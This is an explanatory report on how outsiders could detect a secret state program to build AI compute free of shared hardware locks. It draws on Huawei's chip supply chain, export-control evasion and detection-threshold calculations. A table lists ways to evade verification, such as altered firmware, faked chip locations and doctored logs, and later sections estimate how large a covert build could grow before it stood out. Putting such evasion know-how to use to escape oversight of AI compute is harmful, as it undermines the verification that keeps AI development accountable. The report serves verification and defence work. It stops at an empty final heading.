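# Signs of a secret state program to rebuild AI computing power outside shared control

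## What a covert rebuild of AI compute is and who could notice it

A covert rebuild of AI compute would be a secret state program to build up a supply of AI chips that the state alone controls, replacing chips that other parties can restrict. The scenario comes from research on international AI agreements. Developing the most capable AI systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, whose computing power researchers call "compute". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains that many proposals start with compute because it is physically conspicuous at that scale, inspectors can count it, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

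Nobody has publicly identified a program exactly like this, and the shared controls it would have to escape do not exist yet. Any estimate of what outsiders would notice therefore has to rely on similar cases, mainly past secret weapons programs and China's effort to build advanced chips under export controls.

### Locks with several keyholders

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in or attached controls that let someone limit its use or switch it off. The usual design requires a licence, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as a cryptographic key that unlocks the chip for a set number of operations. The chip then shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip so that an attacker can't bypass the control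 by defeating just one.

Multi-keyholder control requires several independent parties to agree before governed chips may run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sketches a version in which a chip begins a job only if every party has cryptographically signed it. The keyholders could be rival governments, each with a veto over large training runs.

Shared control of AI chips through hardware is a long way off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty chip-level mechanisms by readiness. Multiparty control got the lowest grade, "speculative", because no prototype exists and nobody has settled basic questions such as what happens when a keyholder doesn't respond. Ansari estimates that less speculative locks would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to reach enough chips. Meanwhile, the number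 of chips without these locks would keep growing.

A rebuild is a state's effort to replace governed chips with ungoverned compute, meaning AI computing power that no outside keyholder can limit. The locks cannot prevent this because they bind only the chips that carry them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concedes that a state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by going back to making unlocked ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists secret manufacture and stockpiles of older chips among the threats to such a regime. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips before it takes effect.

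### From silicon wafer to working cluster

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across. In a chip factory, or fab, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography tool prints a circuit pattern on it. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, add new material and measure the result. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times over several months to build up the chip's layers. The most advanced lithography tools use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose short wavelength prints very fine features in one pass. Older tools use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and need several passes for the finest layers, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

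A finished wafer holds a few dozen large processors, which a saw cuts into separate pieces called dies. Each processor uses data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so a packaging plant mounts the processor right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Separate memory fabs make these stacks from memory dies. The packaged chips go onto boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks. Fast network links join thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on a single task. The cluster sits in a data center that supplies electricity and removes heat.

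Very few companies work at the early stages of this chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count one maker of EUV tools (ASML, of the Netherlands) and three of HBM, and note that TSMC dominates both processor manufacturing and advanced packaging. They conclude that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. Their conclusion applies to a plant whose existence is secret, and is less reassuring about a known plant whose owner conceals what it makes. The second arrangement seems more natural for a rebuild.

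The late stages are easier to hide because a state can split them up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a state that already had AI chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, and therefore recommends that verifiers track chips rather than buildings.

Analysts add up chips of different makes in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022. Globaïa's *The Build-out* converts chips by their throughput in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work. The measure ignores memory and networking, so a large number of weak chips can have a high total and still perform badly as a cluster. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's stock above 15 million H100e in January 2026. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e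 would have been less than one percent of that, but it could still be enough to train a frontier model, which by Barnett's figures may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

### What an observer has to find out

There are four questions to answer about a suspected program: whether it exists, what it is for, how large it is, and how far along it is. Each needs different evidence, and answering one may not help answer the others. If a country openly builds chip plants that it says are for phones and cars, there is no doubt that a program exists, but there is still much doubt about its purpose. A defector might settle whether a program exists and what it is for, but know nothing about its output.

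Purpose is the hardest to judge from outside, because a fab that makes governed chips would look the same from the air as one that makes ungoverned chips. Inspectors inside the building could judge it much better. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could take sample chips partway through production to check for the required mechanism, and could use floor space or the number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips the plant could make. Without such access, an observer must rely on signs, which are things an outsider can observe that are more likely if a rebuild is under way than if it is not.

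Wasil and colleagues want verification to give reliable warnings early, before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. When reliability and speed conflict, there is a good case for preferring the earlier warning. Warning time is the time between outsiders recognizing a rebuild and its completion. Suppose a rebuild takes four years. An agency that sees even odds of a rebuild after one year has three years left to ask for inspections, redirect satellites and question suppliers, and can resolve much of its doubt in that time. If it instead waits for proof, and gets it after three and a half years, it has six months left.

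Waiting for the most visible evidence leaves little time to respond. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a page by a research group that tracks the industry, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. By the time that evidence appears, the chips exist or are on their way.

Detecting the cluster late is worse if a training run has already succeeded, because outsiders would find the equipment but not the model. A finished AI model is a set of files, about a terabyte for the leading openly published ones, and Barnett points out that a state could not convincingly show others that it had deleted every copy. The model would also run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

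The speed of detection also affects whether a state would be tempted to try a covert rebuild. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* presents a simple game-theoretic model in which an agreement stays stable if others detect a defection soon enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the race at 75 percent or less. The result also requires that the parties put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10 percent or more and consider victory less than 1.5 times better than the existing balance. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the numbers are best treated as illustrative.

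A mistaken accusation can also damage the agreement it was supposed to protect, and governments stop listening to an agency that raises too many false alarms. Early suspicion is therefore a good reason for small steps that a government can reverse, such as requesting a site visit, but a poor reason for sanctions or force.

### Who is in a position to notice

Intelligence agencies can find out the most without anyone's consent. They can intercept communications, recruit sources, follow money through front companies (firms that hide who is really buying or building) and steal records from an electricity grid. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect such unilateral methods to reveal the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investments in compute or power, but to be of limited use for learning what the computers are doing. This limit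 matters less here than in most treaty problems, because a rebuild consists largely of investment. But the agencies often cannot show their evidence without exposing its source, so other governments have to take their word for it.

Treaty inspectors can see inside only the buildings that a state opens to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that they visit suspect sites and check data centers for hidden rooms, and that these visits be supplemented with documents from the firms that supply specialised data center components. Military sites are the obvious gap. Barnett expects that states may refuse to include chips held in sensitive military data centers, and they could give an innocent reason for refusing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats clusters above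 100,000 H100e as hard to hide, but still considers proving that a party has no secret project running on undeclared chips a significant challenge. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls undeclared facilities of this kind "dark compute".

Researchers outside government work from commercial satellite images and public records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the images as a useful check on permits and company statements, which analysts cannot rely on alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its public database covered 45 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent. Epoch found some sites by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft sites it came across while looking for a Meta site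 in an Ohio business park. Most of the database covers the United States, where permits are public and the companies were not hiding their sites. A state secretly rebuilding its computing power would hide its sites and keep any permits from the public, so these methods would probably catch less than 45 percent of its capacity.

Journalists rely more on people than on pictures. They can talk to former employees, suppliers and people who live near a building site, and anyone can challenge what they publish. But they cannot compel anyone to answer, and sources may have their own reasons for talking.

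Insiders are the only observers likely to know the program's purpose directly. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them in secret without someone noticing their absence. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers, modeled on the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Because a determined state could stop its employees from making contact, they also suggest regular in-person interviews. The state could also protect its secret by keeping the organisation small, which is easier for a hidden data center than for a fab.

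### Methods with and without access

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods into three classes according to whose cooperation they require. National technical means, a term from arms control, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Access-dependent methods need its permission. Hardware-dependent methods need rules about how manufacturers design chips. They also list ways a state might evade each method.

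| Class | Method | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Underground sites; heat pumped into a large body of water |
| | Whistleblowers | Secrecy measures; a small organisation |
| | Energy monitoring | Masked consumption; a data center inside a power plant |
| | Customs data | Local manufacture of chips; use of older chips |
| | Financial intelligence | Shell companies |
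| Access-dependent | Data center inspections | Concealed hardware; doctored logs |
| | Chip plant inspections | Concealed manufacturing capacity |
| | AI developer inspections | Concealed code; work in an unregistered organisation |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Altered chips; faked location |
| | Chip-based reporting | Altered firmware; training spread over many sites |

The list was designed for a state that hides data centers or forbidden training runs, and it applies differently to a rebuild. On the list, local manufacture is a way around customs records, but in a rebuild it is the violation itself, so customs data on tools and materials are more useful than data on finished chips. The third class loses most of its value because ungoverned chips would carry no tracker and send no reports. At best, it would show that governed chips had moved or stopped reporting. Suspicion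 would therefore have to come from the first class, and inspections, where the state allows them, would test it. Inspectors and analysts would need to combine several methods to cover the gaps in each.

Most of the public evidence on how well such detection works concerns China, the most closely watched case, because export controls have led governments, think tanks and reporters to follow its chip industry in detail. This is not evidence of a covert rebuild, and China pursues chip self-sufficiency as declared policy.

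The Chinese case probably also makes detection look easier than it would be elsewhere. A country that lacks the best tools has to buy, copy or invent them, and each of these leaves traces at home or abroad. A state that already has advanced fabs on its territory, as in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, would leave much less evidence, because it would need no unusual tool orders, new plant or recruiting drive. It could make chips without the lock on an existing production line, among ordinary orders, and outsiders would have to catch it by sampling the wafers or counting the finished chips.

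## Turning a compute target into a list of things to look for

A state that wants ungoverned compute could hoard chips before controls apply, smuggle them in afterwards, switch an existing fab to chips without locks, build a new fab with imported tools, or build one with domestic tools. It could also mix these routes. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has combined processor dies from Taiwan, hoarded Korean memory and a growing share of Chinese parts. The signs to look for depend on the route and on how much compute the state wants.

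Most of the durations below come from China, which has faced US restrictions on AI chip sales since October 2022. These durations are only a proxy for how long a rebuild would take.

### Five routes to ungoverned chips

Hoarding happens in the open because buying the chips is still legal. After the first US controls, the American chip designer Nvidia made slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers and sold them for a year, until a new rule stopped the sales. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in that year above $9 billion, though this includes chips of little use for AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers then took about 1.5 million of an even weaker model, the H20, before April 2025. Together these H20s were equal to 224,000 H100e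 in computing power. Memory moved even faster, with Samsung shipping seven million HBM stacks to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

The sign to look for is an unusually large chip order, which can become public before delivery. IFP's *The H20 Problem* drew attention to orders from three Chinese firms for 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, while the US government could still block them. But any company expecting a ban would also stock up. Where buying chips is possible, it is also years faster than making them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200s imported in 2026 would exceed what China could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

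Smuggling starts once a state can no longer buy chips legally. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before the stricter rule of October 2023, but industry sources told it that large operations were running by early 2024. By the middle of that year, journalists had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, with evidence that each had made more than $100 million in sales. One sign of smuggling is mismatched paperwork, such as different billing and shipping addresses. Singapore was the billing address for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one financial year but the shipping address for only 2 percent. Such a gap can be innocent, because multinational companies often pay through regional offices. Inspections can also fail, because smugglers have copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines before inspectors arrived.

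A state can also smuggle unfinished chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC ended up with Huawei, and calls this a violation of export controls.

To switch an existing fab, the state changes the chip design, runs the wafers and packages the chips. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip roadmap allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes four more months from sale to deployment. The change is hard to detect even with access to the chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* surveys ways to check that a chip contains what it should and finds that no single technique is sufficient. The earliest signs are therefore more likely to be discrepancies elsewhere, such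 as fewer locked chips than the fab's wafers should yield, or memory purchases that its declared products don't explain. However, a bad production run could also cause a shortfall in locked chips, and a new product line could account for the extra memory.

A new fab with imported tools takes much longer to start producing chips, and it can be detected much earlier. Huawei is the best-documented case. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes a rapidly growing, state-backed network of fabs around the company. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024, becoming the world's fourth-largest customer. In September 2025, after roughly three years of purchases, it still outsourced all its high-volume production.

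Developing domestic chipmaking tools takes the longest. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and CSIS quotes the head of ASML as saying that the ban on EUV sales will leave China 10 to 15 years behind. Developing tools also tends to start with buying foreign ones, because engineers need something to copy. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought over $9 billion of tools, partly to equip its fabs and partly to reverse-engineer them. In its first years, a program to develop domestic tools may therefore look from outside like a program to make chips with imported ones.

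Whatever their source, the chips end up in a data center, which takes time to build. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, the land was cleared in October 2023 and the first AI building was working in June 2025, 20 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Later buildings took about two years each from the start of work on the shell. A state that already has suitable buildings can skip the construction.

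| Route | Signs, in rough order | Durations from known cases | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | Large orders; a jump in imports; chips in storage | One month for 7 million HBM stacks, from Patel and colleagues; one year of legal sales of weakened chips, from CSIS | Fear of a ban; a boom in AI services |
| Smuggling | Mismatched billing and shipping; servers missing at inspection; middlemen who talk | A few months from new rule to large-scale smuggling, from CSIS | Regional billing offices; resale |
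| Switching a fab | Unexplained memory purchases; too few locked chips for the wafers used; new chips in old halls | Five months from wafer to chip, from Epoch AI; four from sale to deployment, from Cottier and Bye | Poor yield; a change of product |
| New fab, imported tools | Tool orders; construction; hiring; material purchases; first wafers | About three years of tool buying before volume production, from Patel and colleagues | Demand for phone and car chips |
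| New fab, domestic tools | Money and staff for toolmakers; copied machines; prototypes; then a fab as above | Advanced lithography after 2030, from Epoch AI | A wish to replace foreign suppliers |

The order is an inference from how production works, and a careful state could change parts of it, for example by buying memory years ahead.

### How much warning each route gives

Warning time is the completion date minus the date of the first visible sign, minus the delay before someone recognizes the sign for what it is:

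$$W = T_{\text{completion}} - T_{\text{sign}} - D$$

This section uses a target of 500,000 H100e, the size of the covert project in AI 2040, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China put their AI chips under joint control, and the covert project diverts existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that these hidden chips are the 1.5 percent that verifiers fail to locate. This section assumes instead that a state has to make the chips.

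On a fast route, the state switches an existing fab to the secret program and puts the chips into halls it already has. If it starts the wafers evenly over 12 months, the last chips come out in month 17 and are running by month 21. Suppose the first visible sign comes in month 5, when locked chips due from the fab fail to appear, and analysts need six months to rule out a production problem. The warning time is then 21 − 5 − 6 = 10 months.

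A government can take ten months to act on a problem it already understands. Former US officials told CSIS that by December 2022 they understood that Nvidia's weakened chips were defeating the purpose of the controls, but the rule that fixed this came in October 2023. At that speed, the response to a ten-month rebuild would arrive just as the rebuild finished.

On a slow route, the state builds a fab with imported tools. Huawei's experience suggests that volume production would begin 36 months after the first tool purchases. Making and installing the chips would take the same 21 months, so the project would finish in month 57. If the purchases are visible from the start but outsiders take two years to work out their purpose, the warning time is 57 − 0 − 24 = 33 months. Two years is roughly the time between the start of Huawei's equipment spending and the publication of *Fab Whack-A-Mole*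 in the fall of 2024. This delay is probably pessimistic, since others may well have noticed sooner.

The two recognition delays are the least certain numbers in these calculations, and they matter far more on the fast route. With the same two-year delay, outsiders would recognize the switched fab eight months after the rebuild was complete.

The amount of warning also depends on what counts as complete. A fab that makes 500,000 H100e in a year makes 50,000 in about five weeks, and those chips could be running in month 10. In the fast example, analysts reach their conclusion in month 11. That is ten months before the full program is complete, but too late to warn of this first cluster, which may already be large enough to train a frontier model.

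### From computing power to wafers, memory and megawatts

Cottier and Bye estimate that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, is equivalent to around 0.76 H100e. Reaching a target of 500,000 H100e would therefore take about 658,000 Ascend 910Cs. Each has two processor dies, so the program would need about 1.32 million working dies.

Epoch AI gives the area of one die as about 665 square millimetres. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer of diameter *d*, with dies of area *A*, is

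$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where the second term removes the partial dies at the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer this gives 106 − 26 = 80 dies. Many of them won't work. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Financial Times report that the yield of Huawei's AI chips had reached nearly 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. At 40 percent, a wafer gives 32 good dies, and the target needs about 41,000 wafers, or 3,400 a month for a year.

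As for memory, TrendForce reports that Huawei's single-die 910B chip carries four HBM stacks. The 910C combines two 910Bs, so each one needs eight stacks, or 5.3 million in all. Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million stacks would supply 1.6 million 910Cs, which is also about eight per chip.

The electricity estimate can come from Horinger, where Epoch AI puts 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, a figure it bases mainly on satellite images of cooling equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, so 500,000 H100e would draw about 1.05 GW. Epoch AI assumes that equipment fills about 76 percent of the racks at Horinger. At the same occupancy, the new halls would need enough cooling for nearly 1.4 GW, so they would look bigger from above than their power draw implies. Horinger's current chips occupy three buildings, so the target would fill about 19 buildings of the same average size. Scaling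 up Epoch AI's cost estimate for the site gives a total of about $40 billion.

| Requirement | 500,000 H100e | 50,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C chips | 658,000 | 66,000 |
| Working processor dies | 1.32 million | 132,000 |
| Wafers at 40 percent yield | 41,000 | 4,100 |
| Wafers a month over one year | 3,400 | 340 |
| HBM stacks | 5.3 million | 530,000 |
| IT power | 1.05 GW | 105 MW |
| Buildings of Horinger's average size | 19 | 2 |
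| Capital cost at Horinger's rate | $40 billion | $4 billion |

The program would leave a much larger trace in electricity use and buildings than in wafer production. The full target is more than six times what runs today at Horinger, which Cottier and Bye think is already one of the largest AI data centers in China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, by an estimate that Patel and colleagues call conservative. The program would take 6 percent of that capacity. If SMIC's yield were 40 percent, losing those wafers would cut its output of working chips by as much as a drop in yield of a little over two percentage points, and outsiders don't know its yield nearly that precisely.

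The same program is much larger relative to the supply of AI chips alone. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and the program's 658,000 would be nearly three-quarters of that. A state couldn't take that many from the normal supply without customers complaining. To avoid that, it would have to take wafers from other products, such as phone chips. Patel and colleagues argue that Chinese phone companies could get their chips from TSMC instead.

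Memory falls in between, and its visibility depends on when the state bought it. The 5.3 million stacks are fewer than Samsung shipped to China in that one month of 2024. But in 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about two million stacks in 2026. At that rate, the target would have absorbed more than two and a half years of its output. This sign will weaken if Chinese production grows as planned. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Huawei could make around a million H100e a year using only Chinese HBM.

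A state could also use AI chips without HBM, which an analyst who counts only HBM would miss. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory, and Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026. Their lower bandwidth suits them to one stage of running finished models but makes them less useful for other work.

### How far the estimates could be off

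The wafer count depends most on yield. Saleem, in *Mizuho*, reports a bank analyst's estimate of about 30 percent for SMIC, which would raise the total to 55,000 wafers. At the earlier figure of 20 percent, it would be 82,000. Yields normally improve with practice, and at 60 percent the state would need only 27,000. The calculation also leaves out chips spoiled in packaging. Losing a tenth of the chips at that stage would increase the wafers and memory needed by about 11 percent.

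The power ratio has an even wider range. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval for the computing power at Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Dividing the same 170 MW by each end puts the power needed for the target between 0.6 and 2.4 GW. That probably overstates the uncertainty, because some of the interval comes from doubt about the 170 MW itself. Still, no other input's stated range changes any of the totals by a factor of four.

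Choosing the Ascend 950 would reduce the number of wafers the state needs but increase the electricity. The chip has about half the performance of an H100, so the state would need a million of them, but its two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI notes that yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. At the defect density that gives the 910C a 40 percent yield, the smaller die would yield about 58 percent, and 24,000 wafers would be enough. Epoch AI expects a sixth building at Horinger, equipped with Ascend 950s, to add 37,000 H100e and use 135 MW. At that rate, the target would need 1.8 GW.

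The die area and the number of memory stacks are much firmer. The 0.76 conversion looks firm too, since TrendForce relays a similar figure of nearly 80 percent of an H100, but it describes performance on paper, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. A state that wanted the useful output of 500,000 H100s would need more chips than this calculation gives, and every footprint would grow in proportion.

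None of this changes which footprints are large. The power draw would be more than three times Horinger's present load even at 0.6 GW, while even 82,000 wafers over a year would take up only 11 percent of SMIC's estimated capacity.

### A program one-tenth the size

At 50,000 H100e, several of these signs nearly disappear. The fab would have to supply 340 wafers a month, about half a percent of SMIC's capacity, which is too small a gap for any outside estimate of yield to reveal. The memory comes to about a quarter of CXMT's forecast output for 2026, or less than a tenth of Samsung's one-month rush. The 105 MW power draw would still be visible, but two buildings using that much would look like an ordinary data center. The state could also split the chips among ten sites of about 5,000 H100e each, close to the size that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes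 as easy to hide. Each site would draw about 10 MW. The full program, split the same way, would need a hundred such sites, with staff and suppliers for each.

A small program might not need a fab. Nvidia's B300 is worth about 2.5 H100e, so 20,000 of them would reach the target. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each, they would cost $800 million before any smuggler's markup. The eight smuggling networks found in 2024 had together sold at least roughly that much.

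## Tracking imports of chipmaking tools, parts and materials

A state that needs a new fab but can't make the tools has to buy them abroad. Each purchase leaves a record with the seller and usually with customs offices in both countries. An analyst can use these records to assess whether a country is buying more chipmaking capacity than its declared plants need.

### Choosing what to follow

The most useful imports to track are items that every advanced fab needs and few countries sell, and lithography tools fit best. According to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, only ASML and the Japanese companies Canon and Nikon can make commercially viable machines. For a country without EUV, the important tools are immersion DUV machines, which print finer features by holding a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

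Imports of deposition tools, which lay down thin films, and etch tools, which cut patterns into them, can be a better sign of a secret program than imports of lithography tools, even though they have more suppliers. Industry sources told CSIS in December 2024 that SMIC had enough lithography tools for 85,000 wafers a month across its two advanced plants. It was making only about 20,000 a month with its 7-nanometre process, which is used for Huawei's AI chips, because it was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Buying more of those tools would have raised output soon, while another lithography tool would probably have gone unused.

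Fabs also need a steady supply of parts, servicing and materials. Photoresist, the light-sensitive film that coats the wafer, has a limited shelf life, so a fab can't run for years on one large purchase. But photoresist is harder to track than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the quantities are small and the international customs code groups it with photographic chemicals. HBM has only three main makers.

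Spare parts can show that old machines are doing new work. *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, from Tom's Hardware, relays a Financial Times report that fabs are getting wafer stages, optics and sensors through secondary channels. But the same parts would also keep a phone-chip plant running. Industry sources told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers already take parts from one machine to repair another.

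### Comparing records from both ends

An analyst can use customs data to total a country's imports of chipmaking machines by country of shipment. Nikkei Asia did this for China in 2025. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34 percent to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. The fall in direct US imports doesn't by itself show that US suppliers were losing the Chinese market, because they may also ship machines from other countries.

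Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* reports fiscal 2025 revenue from China of $8.53 billion for Applied Materials, $6.21 billion for Lam Research and $4.01 billion for KLA, the three leading US toolmakers. All three have expanded production in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Lam could not export one advanced etching chamber to China from its US factories, but could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia if no Americans took part.

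These revenues total almost $19 billion, while the customs figures for the three countries of shipment total about $11 billion. The $8 billion difference doesn't show that tools were hidden, because toolmakers also earn money from servicing, ship from other countries, and have fiscal years that don't match the calendar year. A sudden change in the gap would be more informative if none of these reasons explained it.

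Comparing exporters' records with importers' records provides another check. If one country records exporting 100 machines to a second country, but the second records only 80 arriving, the other 20 need explaining. They may still be at sea, or a trading hub may have sent them on to another buyer. Company registers can help identify that buyer. C4ADS (2026) combined corporate data with Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted AI chips, and the same method could work for chipmaking tools.

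Governments can go further because they can ask sellers who their customers are. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* drew on toolmakers' sales data and found that substitute companies had bought US equipment that restricted Chinese companies could not buy. National import totals would not have revealed this. Regional import figures are the closest public equivalent to the sales data. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) finds that imports are increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. This narrows the search, but China's chip industry is also expanding openly in those places.

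### How much China normally buys

The best recent estimate of China's lithography purchases comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank that wants to ban the sale of immersion tools to China. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* reports that CTS estimates Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 were of one model, the NXT:1980i, which can make the 7-nanometre processors in Huawei's AI chips. The total excludes foreign-owned fabs in China and includes machines that have since been retired or left the country.

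According to the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, Chinese-owned fabs took about 70 percent of ASML's immersion tools in 2024 and 68 percent in 2025. The article cautions that nobody can reproduce the estimate from ASML's published accounts. Space War, reporting on the House committee's investigation, also gives 70 percent for 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022.

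Purchases then fell sharply. The HK01 investment column *海豚研究｜阿斯麥ASML* reports that ASML shipped 17 immersion tools worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 20 fewer than in the previous quarter, and attributes the drop mainly to lower Chinese buying.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of ASML's system sales | 41% | 33% | 19% in the first quarter, 14% in the second | Tom's Hardware |
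| NXT:1980i tools imported by Chinese-owned fabs | About 90 | About 89 | Not available | Lianhe Zaobao |
| ASML's immersion tool sales worldwide | 129 | 131 | 17 in the first quarter | Tom's Hardware; HK01 |
| China's chip tool imports from Singapore | About $4.9 billion | $5.7 billion | Not available | Nikkei Asia |
| China's chip tool imports from Malaysia | Under $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | Not available | Nikkei Asia |
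| China's chip tool imports from the United States | About $3 billion | About $2 billion | Not available | Nikkei Asia |

China's purchases of chipmaking tools are hard to predict, even for the supplier. In July 2025 ASML forecast that China would provide around 25 percent of that year's revenue, but the actual figure was 33 percent, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog Fueled Surge* (2026).

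Purchases could rise again for ordinary reasons. 芯东西's *光刻机卖爆！阿斯麦：中国市场很稳，英特尔是No.1* (2026) quotes ASML's finance chief as expecting China to provide about 20 percent of 2026 sales, with growth coming mainly from equipment for older kinds of logic chip. China's customs chief has announced broader imports of advanced equipment and key components through 2030, according to Xinhua's *China to expand imports of advanced tech equipment in 2026-2030* (2026). If imports rose in 2027, an analyst would therefore have an official explanation published before the rise.

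### How large a surge would stand out

CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i can support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-equivalent chips a year in a fab that has the other equipment it needs. The program of 500,000 H100e described earlier needs 658,000 such chips, so seven machines would be enough. They would cost about €600 million at HK01's estimate of €85 million each. China spent more than €8 billion on ASML's machines in 2025, according to *中國穩居ASML最大市場 自主化鏈條加速成形*, an article from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網.

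Whether seven extra machines would be noticeable depends on how well the analyst can predict normal purchases. Let *B* be the expected number of machines in a year and *e* the typical forecasting error as a fraction of *B*. A common rule of thumb treats a departure as unusual if it exceeds twice the typical error, which gives a minimum surge of

$$S_{\min} = 2eB$$

ASML's 2025 forecast was too low by 8 percentage points out of 25, or 32 percent. If that is the typical error and 89 machines is the normal level, a surge would have to be twice the typical error to stand out, or 2 × 0.32 × 89 = 57 machines. That is eight times what the program needs. At the same output per machine, a state could aim for about four million H100e a year before its lithography purchases alone stood out.

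One missed forecast is a crude measure of typical error, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even an analyst who could predict Chinese purchases to within 5 percent would notice only a surge of nine or more machines. A program that made its own memory would need more than seven machines and would be somewhat easier to detect. Seven extra machines would stand out much more in a country that normally bought two immersion tools a year, and the authority that licenses ASML's exports would probably question the order before it shipped.

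The state might not need to buy any extra machines. It could divert seven of the 89 it was already buying, about 8 percent, to the secret program without changing total imports. The only sign would be a shortage at the plants that were supposed to receive them.

Imports of chipmaking tools have surged for reasons other than a secret program. In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir describes Chinese buyers stockpiling before a round of export controls because they expected a ban, with purchases large enough to move Dutch trade statistics.

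### How Huawei obtained two million dies from TSMC

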